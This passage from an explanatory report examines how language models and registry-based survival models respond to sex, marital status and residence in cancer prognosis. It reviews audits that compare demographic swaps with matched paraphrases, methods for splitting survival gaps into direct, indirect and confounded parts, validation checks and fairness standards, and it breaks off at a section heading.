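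"Demographics" here means age, sex, race and smoking history, so the figures do not isolate sex. Neither dataset's inputs included marital status or place of residence. In MSK-CHORD, predictions from demographics alone ranked patients little better than chance. The rankings were better at Providence, where the forest outperformed the language model. Missing data may explain part of that difference, because the forest can learn from blank fields, while the written descriptions given to the language model omit them.

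A C-index of 0.52 does not show that a patient's predicted survival would stay the same if her description gave a different sex, for the same reason that a low importance rank does not. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues did not rerun descriptions with the sex changed, and they state that they did not check whether the model performs equally well across demographic groups.

They did measure how much the answer varies when the input stays the same. Across three runs of the MSK-CHORD descriptions, the predicted survival time for a given patient had an average standard deviation of 0.23 years, or nearly three months. The difference between two single answers would then have a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.23 = 0.33 years, or four months. A tester would be looking for an effect of about that size. For a patient with a 30% chance of surviving five years and a constant hazard, the hazard ratio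 of 0.89 for women in SEER would give a woman about four months more expected survival over the next ten years than a man.

A single swap on one patient therefore cannot reveal a sex difference of the documented size. Averaging over the 1,562 lung cancer patients in the MSK-CHORD test set would shrink this run-to-run noise to about three days. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because it can recur every time the tester uses the same words.

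### Comparing a swap with a harmless edit

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much of the apparent effect of a swap comes from rewording. They took 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient and left out those where gender matters to the answer. A small language model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender words, and 14.1% when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference of 0.8 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure alone does not show gender bias.

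The harmless edit has to be about as large as the swap. In a separate check, when the researchers reworded between 5% and 60% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in a set of patient descriptions, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a rewritten paragraph would therefore understate the swap's effect, and comparing a long addition with a one-word edit would overstate the addition's effect.

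To match the sizes, they count the share of tokens that the swap changes. They then give another language model up to 50 attempts to paraphrase the original so that the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the swap's. In one description, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

The model answers the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase. For each patient i, the researchers calculate the excess change due to the swap:

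E_i = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the model's probabilities for the possible answers on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. It registers changes that a count of altered answers misses, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. A paired t-test checks whether the average of E_i is greater than zero. The share of changed answers is a single number per dataset, so they resample the questions many times and count how often the swap changes no more answers than the paraphrase.

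To check that such a strict test could detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The swap changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than the harmless edit did.

The comparison of 14.9% and 14.1% does not hold for every model. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Gender did seem to affect that model, but the effect was closer to the 1.4-point difference between these rates than to the full 7.4%.

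### The MedPerturb audit and its re-analysis

The same team re-analysed *The MedPerturb Dataset*, an audit that had reached a more worrying conclusion. In that audit, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with 36 medical students. To test the effects of gender and style, they used 100 patient descriptions, half of them summaries of cancer patients and half health questions from Reddit, and excluded conditions tied to one sex. They rewrote each description in four ways: they swapped the gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or added "colorful" language such as exclamations.

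The models and the students answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, should come to a clinic, and needed tests or a referral. The students' answers to the original and rewritten descriptions agreed more closely than the models' did. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence language models more than they influence people.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models, with a matched paraphrase for every rewriting. They ran 120 tests, covering four rewritings, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Only five remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved colorful language in the smaller model, not gender.

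The researchers could not have reached this result by repeating prompts alone. They compared each rewriting with ten repeated answers to the unchanged description, and in 14 of 24 combinations of rewriting, question and model, the answers changed by more than they varied between runs. These included the gender swap on two of the three questions in the larger model. Only two of the 14 changes were also larger than the change caused by the paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may account for some of the drop.

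The re-analysis does not rule out an effect of gender. It used 100 descriptions, and the smaller model recommended tests or a referral for 99% of the originals, which left little room for some answers to change. Paraphrasing can also slightly change the medical meaning, which makes it harder to show that swapping gender has a larger effect than rewording. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the two effects.

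### Audits that report demographic effects

Several larger audits report that demographic details change medical answers, but most did not test a harmless edit for comparison. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added six short introductions to 150 exam questions, one for each combination of two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. Across six models, 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the same model's answer without an introduction.

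Much of this could come from the wording. The program assumed an age of 45 when it found none at the start of a question, and one question it produced began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". A model that answers that version differently may only be misidentifying the patient. The researchers call the exercise a stress test and do not claim to have isolated the effect of race or sex.

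Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, dealt better with chance variation. They gave three Chinese models 19 medical cases in 32 versions each, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran every version 25 times, producing 45,600 responses. Changing a patient characteristic altered the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, with sex having an effect in eight and income in five. No group consistently had worse results, which is roughly the pattern that sensitivity to wording would produce.

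Other differences had a consistent direction and are harder to attribute to rewording. The models recommended referral to another hospital more often for ethnic minorities, people on low incomes and the uninsured. In another 51,039 ratings of patients' needs, they rated patients with higher incomes or insurance as having healthier relationships with others. A model that infers support at home from income could use that inference in a prognosis, much as a registry model uses marital status as a proxy for help at home.

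Only one of these audits covers place of residence, and its patients were children in an emergency department. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to rate the urgency of 352 cases on a five-level scale. They then added one phrase at a time to the cases, such as one saying that the family's home was urban with a major hospital nearby, or rural with few specialists. The prompt told the models to ignore such facts.

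One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 16.8% of cases after the urban phrase and 16.5% after the rural one. Since opposite facts had nearly the same effect, the model was probably reacting mostly to the presence of an extra sentence. After the researchers trained the model further on triage cases, the rates fell to 4.0% and 5.7%. The phrases still differed in direction, with the rural phrase making 5.1% of ratings more urgent and 0.6% less urgent, compared with 2.6% and 1.4% for the urban phrase. Greater urgency for a child who lives far from specialists may be reasonable, although the prompt forbade it.

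### An audit that asked for a prognosis

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested prognosis for teeth rather than cancer. They showed three commercial models 705 dental X-rays with an identical patient history. Each model received every X-ray 12 times, once with each of ten combinations of sex and race, once with both fields marked "Not stated", and once without the fields, for a total of 25,380 requests. The models rated the prognosis from 1 (excellent) to 5 (hopeless).

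Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 of a category better than men's, equivalent to about four in every 100 women moving up one category. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated women's prognosis 0.014 of a category worse, and GPT-5.4 showed no difference. The shifts in Claude and Gemini were statistically robust, but they cannot both reflect a real difference between men and women.

The control prompts suggest that most individual changes had little to do with the patient's sex or race. Writing "Not stated" in the sex and race fields, instead of leaving them out, changed Claude's prognosis for 37 of the 705 images (5.2%). Filling in an actual sex and race changed it in 6.2% of comparisons. The comparison between men and women is cleaner, because those prompts differ by little more than the word for the patient's sex. But the researchers used only one prompt template, so another phrasing might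 give a different result.

The models also disagreed about what the X-rays showed. With no demographic details, Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82% of the images, and the other two diagnosed impacted teeth in more than 83%. The choice of model mattered far more in this study than the patient's recorded sex. Nobody checked the answers against a dentist's judgement, so the audit does not show which model was right.

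### Why the two sets of findings can both hold

Rewording a prompt shifts a model's answers in both directions, and these shifts largely cancel out on average. A demographic detail may shift the answers slightly in one direction, which a test that measures only the size of each change can miss.

Suppose that rewording a patient's description changes a model's five-year survival prediction at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points. Changing "married" to "widowed" causes the same random variation but also lowers every prediction by two points. If the tester ignores the direction of the changes, the average is 4.0 points for rewording and 4.3 points for widowhood, and 100 patients are too few to distinguish them. If the tester keeps the signs, the average is about zero for rewording and −2 points for widowhood, which is four standard errors from zero.

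Yang and colleagues recommend a signed test like this when there is reason to expect an effect in a particular direction, and they show that it works. They gave two models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, although the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher than with the harmless edit.

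The researchers did not apply their signed test to DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes/no decisions about people. They used only unsigned tests, which ignore the direction of a change, so they could have missed a consistent shift. In these tests, none of the 14 demographic changes had a larger effect than the paraphrase. But describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.0 in the larger Llama model, enough to take a probability from 50% to 73%.

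The studies suggest that the raw rate of changed answers greatly overstates how sensitive language models are to demographic details. The shifts that remain under better controls are mostly small, and their direction can differ between models.

### Untested for cancer

In the exam questions, gender had no bearing on the correct answer, so any effect beyond that of rewording the question was a mistake. A cancer prognosis often should differ by sex, since survival differs between men and women in many cancers. None of these audits compares the size of a language model's shift with the survival difference in registry data.

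None of them varies marital status either, and the only evidence on place of residence comes from urgency ratings for children. Survprompt would make the effect of marital status fairly easy to test. A tester could add "widowed" or "married" to each of the 1,562 lung cancer descriptions, prepare a matched paraphrase of each, and compare the survival curves. This would be one step in a longer series of checks.

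A program assembled Survprompt's descriptions from records, whereas patients write in their own words. In the re-analysis of MedPerturb, colorful language changed the smaller model's advice on managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. If a similar effect exists for survival, two patients with the same tumour could get different prognoses because one sounds more frightened.

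## How can developers tell a real disparity from a spurious one?

An altered-input test cannot answer this question alone, partly because its result depends on which other fields the model has.

Suppose that five-year survival is 80% for patients with localised cancer and 20% for patients with metastatic cancer, and that 70% of married patients but only 60% of unmarried ones have localised disease. Overall survival is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% for married patients and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56% for unmarried ones. The six-point gap is real, but a model that includes stage should give marital status no weight, because married and unmarried patients at the same stage have the same chance of survival. Changing "married" to "unmarried" should therefore not change the model's prediction.

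If unmarried patients also do four points worse at each stage, with survival of 76% and 16%, their overall survival drops to 52%. The gap is then 10 points, but the test shows only 4. The other six come from differences in stage, which the tester doesn't change.

Age can widen the gap further. Suppose that patients over 75 do 10 points worse than younger ones at either stage, and that 10% of married and 30% of unmarried patients are over 75. Overall survival is then 61% for married patients and 49% for unmarried ones, a gap of 12 points. How much of it the test shows depends on the model's other inputs:

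| Inputs besides marital status | Change when "married" becomes "unmarried" |
|---|---|
| Stage and age | −4 points |
| Stage only | −6 points |
| Age only | −10 points |
| Neither | −12 points |

All four models can be well calibrated, and none of the four results shows whether the link would hold in other data. The first model's result would still be 4 even if the four-point difference at each stage came entirely from the registry missing more deaths among married patients.

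Real data are less tidy. *The influence of marital status on the stage at diagnosis*, a study of stomach cancer, gives five-year overall survival by stage:

| Stage | Married | Unmarried | Gap in points | Implied hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 60.6% | 44.6% | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| II | 43.4% | 30.8% | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| III | 22.7% | 16.0% | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| IV | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Stage does not explain the whole gap. But these figures are not adjusted for age, and the unmarried group includes widowed patients, who tend to be older. Counting only deaths from the cancer narrows the stage I gap from 16.0 to 12.3 points, so other causes of death account for part of it. A single Cox weight for marital status would be too low for stage I and too high for stage IV.

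The share of the gap that passes through treatment also varies by cancer type. In metastatic breast cancer, chemotherapy accounted for 6.2% of the difference in breast cancer survival and surgery for 6.7%, according to *Association between marital status and all-cause mortality*. In lung cancer, surgery alone accounted for about half. If a model includes treatment, an altered-input test would therefore capture most of the marital gap in metastatic breast cancer but perhaps half or less in lung cancer.

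### Splitting the gap into parts

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives a method for measuring the parts of a disparity that the altered-input test leaves out. The method sorts the other variables into mediators and confounders. Group membership can influence mediators, such as stage and treatment, which in turn affect survival. Confounders vary with group membership but don't result from it, as with age and marital status.

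The method then calculates average survival at time t for mixtures of the two groups. Let V(a, b, c) be the average for patients who have group a's survival at each stage and age, group b's mix of stages and group c's mix of ages:

V(a, b, c) = Σ S(t | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

Here z stands for the confounders and w for the mediators, and the sum runs over all their combinations. Switching from unmarried to married in one position at a time gives these results in the example:

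| Survival at each stage and age | Stage mix | Age mix | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried | Unmarried | Unmarried | 49% |
| Married | Unmarried | Unmarried | 53% |
| Married | Married | Unmarried | 59% |
| Married | Married | Married | 61% |

The first step, of four points, is the direct effect. The second, of six points, is the indirect effect, which passes through stage. The third, of two points, is the confounded part, due to age. They always add up to the full gap:

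gap = [V(1,0,0) − V(0,0,0)] + [V(1,1,0) − V(1,0,0)] + [V(1,1,1) − V(1,1,0)]

In this formula, 1 stands for married and 0 for unmarried. Repeating the calculation at many values of t shows how each part changes with time since diagnosis. When the effect of marital status differs by stage, as in the stomach cancer data, the size of the direct part depends on which group's mix of stages the calculation uses.

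The method requires strong assumptions. Censoring must be unrelated to survival among patients with the same recorded inputs. No unmeasured factor may influence any two of a patient's group, stage and survival. The group must not influence the confounders, and the inputs must stay fixed over time. Sex meets these conditions more easily than marital status does. Poor health, which SEER does not record, can make marriage less likely and early death more likely, but it cannot change a patient's sex. The method would then count the effect of poor health as part of the direct effect of being unmarried.

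Plečko's example is survival after admission to intensive care among 249,958 patients at 181 Australian hospitals, 10,436 of whom were Indigenous. Non-Indigenous patients had a survival advantage that grew for the first three weeks, then shrank, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after 80 days.

The near-zero gap was the sum of large effects in opposite directions. Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, and this indirect effect lowered their survival by almost three points at 50 days and by more at 180, which is a lot when fewer than one patient in ten died. They were also younger, which raised their survival, and they did somewhat better than other patients of the same age, diagnosis and severity. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, found the same pattern in death rates. The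 rate for non-Indigenous patients was 0.4 points lower, with −2.7 from the indirect effect, +1.8 from confounding and +0.5 from the direct effect.

An altered-input test of a model with the same inputs would show only the direct part of the disparity. Changing a patient's record to "Indigenous" would raise the predicted survival, although Indigenous patients are much sicker when they arrive. Plečko warns that unmeasured factors, such as genetic differences and how remote a patient's home is, could distort the split between the direct part and the rest.

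Plečko calls the confounded part "spurious", a usage that *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) traces to a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim. The term means only that belonging to the group did not cause that part of the gap. The two points due to age in the example are spurious in this sense but would recur in any new set of patients with the same ages. A spurious correlation, by contrast, fails in other data, and it can turn up in any of the three parts. Missed deaths among married patients would inflate the direct effect, and inaccurate staging could distort the indirect one. The split shows how a gap arises only if the records are accurate, so developers still need to check them.

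### Six checks

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious. No single result is decisive.

| Check | Points to a real disparity | Points to an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with published estimates | Same direction and similar size in studies with similar adjustments | Opposite direction or far larger effect, with no known reason |
| Refit on resampled data | Same direction in nearly every refit | Direction changes from one refit to the next |
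| Hold out whole regions, hospitals and years | Effect recurs in the data left out | Effect appears only in some places or years |
| Check calibration by group | Predictions match observed survival in every group | Predictions for a group are wrong in the direction of the learned effect |
| Replace a proxy with a direct measure | Effect shrinks as the direct measure takes over | Effect disappears after adding a field for the registry or hospital |
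| Drop the input | Predictions for some groups become less accurate in new data | Accuracy in new data stays the same or improves |

Developers who use someone else's language model cannot refit it or remove "widowed" from its training data. They can still measure how much its prognosis shifts when they change a patient's sex, marital status or place of residence, subtract the shift caused by an edit that should not matter, and compare the result with published estimates of the difference between groups. They can also check the model's calibration within each group.

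#### Comparing with published estimates

Developers should compare a model's disparity with a published figure for the same cancer, and that figure should adjust for stage and treatment if the model includes them. Chen, Yang and colleagues studied marital status in nine cancers and found that, after such adjustment, the advantage of married patients was smallest in lung cancer and largest in bladder cancer. A small effect of marital status is therefore expected in a lung cancer model but would be surprising in a bladder cancer model.

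Their overall figure of 1.36 is a time ratio, not a hazard ratio, and means that married patients' survival times are 36% longer. In the kind of model they used, the hazard ratio is the time ratio raised to the power −k, where k describes how the death rate changes over time. If the rate is constant, k is 1 and the hazard ratio is 0.74. If the rate falls over time and k is 0.7, the hazard ratio is 0.81. A developer who compares 1/1.36 with a Cox model's hazard ratio could therefore find a discrepancy that comes only from the conversion.

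An effect in the opposite direction from what is expected is a warning that a disparity may be spurious. *The Association of Social and Biological Factors with Clinical Outcomes* studied 220 lung cancer patients at a single institution. Patients from areas with little food insecurity had 2.33 times the death rate of those from areas with more, and the ratio for areas with few uninsured residents was 2.39. Taken literally, these results would mean that poverty protects patients. The researchers chose the inputs by backward selection, which starts with many inputs and discards the weakest one at a time. In a small dataset, the remaining inputs often include some that look strong by chance. The hospital may also have attracted unusually sick patients from wealthier areas.

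A disparity in a surprising direction can still be real. Registry data from several countries show that women with bladder cancer do worse than men, unlike in most cancers. A disparity can also depend on age. *Impact of Marital Status on Prognosis of Patients With Invasive Breast Cancer*, which covers 324,062 SEER patients, found that marital status was associated with survival at every stage, but not significantly among patients under 35.

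A model's agreement with a published study can also mislead if both use the same data. Much of the research on marital status uses SEER, so checking a SEER-trained model against a SEER study partly compares the data with itself. An estimate from another country's registry is stronger evidence, provided that the disparity exists there too.

#### Refitting on resampled data

To find out how much of an effect is due to chance, a developer can randomly draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some patients appearing twice and others not at all. The developer can then rebuild the model, rerun the altered-input test, and repeat this a few hundred times. The marginaleffects tutorial uses this method because the software's default margins of error can be much too narrow for Cox predictions. Its interval for the 10-point average drop with hormone treatment runs from −15.4 to −3.5,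 so the direction is stable.

Each round has to repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of inputs. In the study of 220 patients, refitting only the final model would make food insecurity look like a more reliable predictor than it is, because its selection was partly luck. Repeating the selection would show how often food insecurity is chosen.

A developer can also check whether a disparity persists across different types of model. *Persistent racial and socioeconomic inequities in mycosis fungoides survival*, on a rare lymphoma of the skin, compared three models using SEER data: an ordinary Cox model, a version that shrinks weak weights towards zero, and a random survival forest. All three linked survival to age, stage, race and socioeconomic context, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. However, agreement between models trained on one registry cannot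 rule out an error in the records.

#### Holding out whole regions, hospitals and years

Like tissue slides, patient records should not be split at random, because an artefact of one hospital's records can then improve the model's results on both the training and the test data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a methods guide, recommends internal-external cross-validation instead. The developer builds the model on all the data, then repeats the same steps with one region, hospital or study left out and tests the resulting model on that part. The developer does this for each part in turn.

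*Prognostic survival model for people diagnosed with invasive cutaneous melanoma* applied the procedure to nine regions of Queensland, Australia. The model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well in eight regions and better in the ninth, which had only 54 melanoma deaths. In *Development and validation of a new predictive model for breast cancer survival*, a model built in Auckland, New Zealand, was well calibrated in the Waikato region, where more of the patients were Māori.

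These results concern the whole model, and marital status adds so little to accuracy that a model could pass in all nine regions even if its weight for marital status were wrong. The developer therefore also has to estimate the effect of marital status separately in each left-out region and check whether the estimates agree.

Social inputs can improve a model's measured accuracy substantially when no hospital is held out for testing. Delpino, Friebel and colleagues (2026) studied 62,485 patients from a database of 81 hospitals in the Brazilian state of São Paulo in *Machine Learning for Predicting Colorectal Cancer‐Specific Mortality*. With clinical inputs alone, their random forest predicted death from the cancer within two years with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC rose to 0.92 when they added education, type of health coverage, three development indices for the patient's municipality, and the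 distance and travel time to the hospital.

The gain may partly reflect a real disparity, because patients with private insurance died less often. But the researchers split the patients at random, and three municipal indices and a road distance nearly identify a patient's town and hospital, so a forest can learn how training patients from there fared. The average development index was 0.78 for both patients who died and those who survived, so a simple link between poor towns and death cannot explain the gain. None of the other six algorithms had an AUC above 0.84.

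The published counts for the coverage field add up to 79% of the survivors but only 59% of the patients who died, although the researchers say they excluded patients who lacked essential fields. If coverage was blank more often for patients who died, the model could have learned to predict death from the blanks. Coverage was also the most influential input for deaths within two years. Testing the model on hospitals left out of training, and checking the blanks, would show how much of the gain of 0.13 is real.

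*Machine Learning Techniques Used for the Identification of Sociodemographic Factors*, a review, found that cancer studies mostly test their models on data from the same source as the training data. Marital status was a key predictor in *Machine learning for predicting mortality in women diagnosed with breast cancer*, a study from the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, but nobody has tested its models elsewhere.

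Developers can also hold out years, for example by training on patients diagnosed from 2004 to 2012 and testing on those diagnosed from 2013 to 2015. If the effect of county type is similar in both periods, it is less likely to come from a temporary coding practice.

#### Checking calibration by group

If a model predicts 52% survival on average for unmarried patients and 52% of them survive in new data, this supports the difference the model learned. If 56% survive, the real difference is smaller than the model learned, or there is none. If possible, the new data should come from a source with better follow-up, because a model trained on records with missed deaths will look well calibrated on other records with the same fault.

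Many fairness audits instead compare true-positive rates, which are harder to interpret. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) developed models for patients with advanced lung cancer who receive immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour. The project enrolled 2,396 patients at six centres in Europe, Israel and the United States. The main model used nine inputs, including sex and performance status (a doctor's rating of how well the patient copes with daily life), but not marital status or place of residence.

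The true-positive rate for six-month survival is the share of patients who lived at least six months whom the model had predicted would do so. This rate was 0.96 at the Metropolitan Hospital in Athens and significantly lower at the other centres. For disease control, meaning that the cancer did not grow, the true-positive rate was 0.96 in Athens and 0.63 in Milan, but it did not differ significantly between men and women.

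A gap like the one between Athens and Milan can arise even if the model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. Suppose that a model gives every patient either an 80% or a 40% chance, is right on average, and counts anyone above 50% as a predicted survivor:

| Hospital | Patients given 80% | Patients given 40% | Survivors | Survivors correctly predicted | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
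| A | 90 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 0.95 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 56 | 32 | 0.57 |

Hospital A has healthier patients. It would also have a higher false-positive rate, since the model would wrongly predict survival for 18 of its 24 patients who died (0.75) and for 8 of the 44 who died at hospital B (0.18). Prelaj and colleagues found no significant difference in false-positive rates between centres, so a difference in patients may not be the full explanation. But the test set had only 274 patients across five centres, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

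The researchers attribute the gap to uneven data quality, small and unbalanced groups, and performance status, which doctors at different centres may rate differently. They could not predict a patient's centre well, which suggests little bias specific to any one centre. They did not adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons, so the difference between Athens and Milan (p = 0.037) might not be significant after adjustment.

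One of their follow-up methods, which would also help other developers, was to adjust the model's overall level of risk for each centre without changing its weights. If a gap disappears after this adjustment, the centres differ in their average outcomes. If it remains, an input may mean something different at one of them.

A drop in a model's performance at a new centre is not enough to identify the input at fault. At the sixth centre, the University of Chicago, the AUC for survival to 24 months was 0.60, compared with 0.74 in the test set. But 59% of Chicago's patients were women, compared with 35% in the training data, and median survival was 22 months instead of 12. Treatment patterns also differed, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the model's weight for sex was wrong.

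Undetected errors could reach patients. When 20 doctors made predictions with the tool's help, lung cancer specialists followed 72% of its incorrect suggestions about disease control, and other doctors followed 64%.

#### Replacing a proxy with a direct measure

If marital status is a proxy for help at home, adding a field for whether the patient lives with someone who can drive her to treatment should remove most of its effect. The disparity would then be real, but the model would have been using a poor measure of its cause. If the effect stays the same, help at home is probably not the explanation, and the link could still be real or an artefact.

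SEER rarely allows this check. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that it doesn't record the quality or length of a marriage, the spouse's age or income, or the patient's education. State registries can hold more. *Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Colon Cancer Survival* (Adatorwovor, Ogunsanya and colleagues, 2025) included smoking status for patients in Kentucky. The death rate was 24% higher for smokers and 7% higher for residents of Appalachia, a poorer and more rural region.

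Smoking is common in Kentucky and could explain a regional gap. The models included smoking, so it probably does not explain all of the remaining 7%. But the amount smoked was recorded for only 55% of patients, and heavier smoking in Appalachia could still account for some of it.

The same registry study shows how coding can make the check fail. It grouped patients who lived with a partner with those whose marital status was unknown. A partner at home can give the same help as a spouse, but a model trained on these categories cannot learn that.

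Developers can expose an artefact by adding a field that describes the record instead of the patient, such as the registry that supplied it. If this removes the gap between two counties, the registries may collect data differently, or the areas they serve may really differ. The developer would have to look at the records themselves to find out which.

#### Dropping the input

The last check is to retrain the model without the input and compare the two versions. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in this comparison. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested race and ethnicity this way in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 Californian patients who had undergone surgery. The AUC was 0.75 with or without those inputs.

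The calibration slope did differ between the models with and without race. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 (margin of error 1.08 to 1.93) when the model left out race, so it overestimated the risk of recurrence for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. With race included, the slope was 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45). The margins of error overlap, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

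Some other results favoured the simpler model. It ranked Black patients slightly more accurately, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.76. When the researchers let the weight of every input vary by racial and ethnic group, calibration worsened, with a slope of 0.83 overall and 0.58 for the 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The extra weights had probably fitted chance patterns in small groups. The dataset thus contained one group difference worth keeping and others that were mostly noise.

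Leaving race and ethnicity out of a model can make its predictions less accurate for some groups. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* examines a model that doctors use to plan screening by predicting who will develop advanced breast cancer. Without race and ethnicity, the model predicted 61 cases for every 100 observed among Black women and 128 for every 100 among Asian women. When they were included, it predicted 100 for both groups.

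A regression model that includes a variable for a group will almost automatically match that group's average outcome in the training data, whether the link between group and outcome is real or comes from faulty records. Comparing the group's predicted and observed outcomes is therefore informative only in data the model has not seen, preferably from other hospitals.

Losing accuracy when a variable is removed does not always mean that the groups' survival differs, either. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a tool for predicting colorectal cancer and argues that race can compensate for family history being less reliable for one group. Marital status might do something similar if, for example, spouses help patients give a fuller medical history. In that case, the developer should improve the medical history data before deciding whether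 the model needs marital status.

### Cases the checks cannot settle

A disparity can be partly real and partly an artefact. If unmarried patients really do two points worse at each stage, and missed deaths among married patients widen the gap by another two, all six checks could support a four-point effect. Only better records, such as a match with a more complete death index, would separate the real difference from the artefact.

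Predictions can also come true because doctors act on them. Suppose a model gives unmarried patients a slightly worse prognosis and their doctors respond with milder treatment. If those patients then die sooner, the next dataset will contain a larger disparity. That disparity will be real, recur in every hospital that uses the model, and pass the calibration check. To detect this effect, developers would need records of why doctors chose each treatment, or data on patients whose doctors never saw the prediction.

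The remaining difficulty is that real disparities change. According to the review of machine-learning studies, models built on past records adapt poorly to economic shocks, migration and health system reforms. The effect on a model depends on which part of the gap changes. In the example without the age difference, 60% of unmarried patients had localised disease and 52% survived five years. If better screening raised the share with localised disease to 70%, their survival would rise to 58%. A model that includes stage would reflect this automatically, because more unmarried patients would be recorded as having localised disease, but a model without stage would still predict 52%.

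If hospitals instead closed the four-point gap at each stage, say by arranging transport and home care for patients who live alone, the model that includes stage would be four points too pessimistic for every unmarried patient. Holding out the most recent years of data would reveal this only after a delay, because patients diagnosed in 2026 will not have five-year outcomes until 2031. Until then, a developer can check only the early part of their survival curve.

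## Is it fairer to use these inputs or to leave them out?

Even a real survival gap can be unfair to act on. Suppose widowed patients with a certain cancer die sooner than married patients with the same tumour. A model that includes marital status will predict this correctly, but a widow who is denied an operation because of the prediction could object that she is being judged by what happened to other widows. If the developer leaves marital status out, the model will overestimate her survival, and she may miss help that she needs. Which choice is fairer depends on the standard of fairness and on what doctors do with the prediction.

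### Three standards

Equal calibration across groups means that a predicted percentage is equally reliable for everybody. If Y = 1 for patients who are alive at time t and Y = 0 for those who have died, the standard requires, for every predicted chance p,

P(Y = 1 | prediction = p, group a) = P(Y = 1 | prediction = p, group b) = p

A prediction of 60% should therefore mean the same for widowed patients as for married ones.

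Equal error rates is a standard for yes/no decisions. Once a hospital picks a cut-off and counts everyone above it as a predicted survivor, the standard requires

P(predicted survivor | Y = 1, group a) = P(predicted survivor | Y = 1, group b)

P(predicted survivor | Y = 0, group a) = P(predicted survivor | Y = 0, group b)

The top line sets the true-positive rates equal, and the bottom line sets the false-positive rates equal. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (*Towards Fair Predictions*, 2026) link this standard to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. In medicine, they take it to mean that patients with similar needs should have a similar chance of being correctly prioritized, whatever group they belong to.

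Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's prediction would be the same had they belonged to the other group. In its simplest form,

S(t | x', a') = S(t | x, a)

Here x is the patient's other inputs as recorded, and x' is what those inputs would have been if the patient had always belonged to group a'. The altered-input test changes a to a' but keeps x, so it measures only the part of a gap that comes directly from the group input. Counterfactual fairness also covers the effects of group membership on the other inputs.

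A model without a field for marital status always passes the altered-input test, because there is nothing to change, but it can still fail the counterfactual standard. In the earlier example, 70% of married patients and 60% of unmarried patients have localised cancer. If marriage itself causes the earlier diagnosis, about 10 of every 100 unmarried patients have metastatic cancer that doctors would have found while it was still localised if the patients had been married. A model that uses only stage gives these ten the 20% survival chance for metastatic cancer instead of the 80% for localised cancer.

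To meet the standard, a developer would have to either drop every input that marital status influences, including stage and probably treatment, or estimate some underlying factor that marital status does not influence. An oncologist has little use for a prognosis that ignores stage. The standard also depends on causal claims that nobody can check for an individual, such as how far a widow's cancer would have spread if her husband had lived. For sex, it is hard even to say what it would mean for a patient to have been the other sex, because sex affects the body from before birth and few of the patient's inputs would stay the same.

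Counterfactual fairness seems better suited to some decisions than to others. If a hospital is allocating something that people should not miss out on because they were diagnosed late, it makes sense to ask what would have happened without the disadvantage. The approach seems less suited to telling a patient how long she is likely to live, because she wants to know about the cancer she has.

### Why the standards conflict

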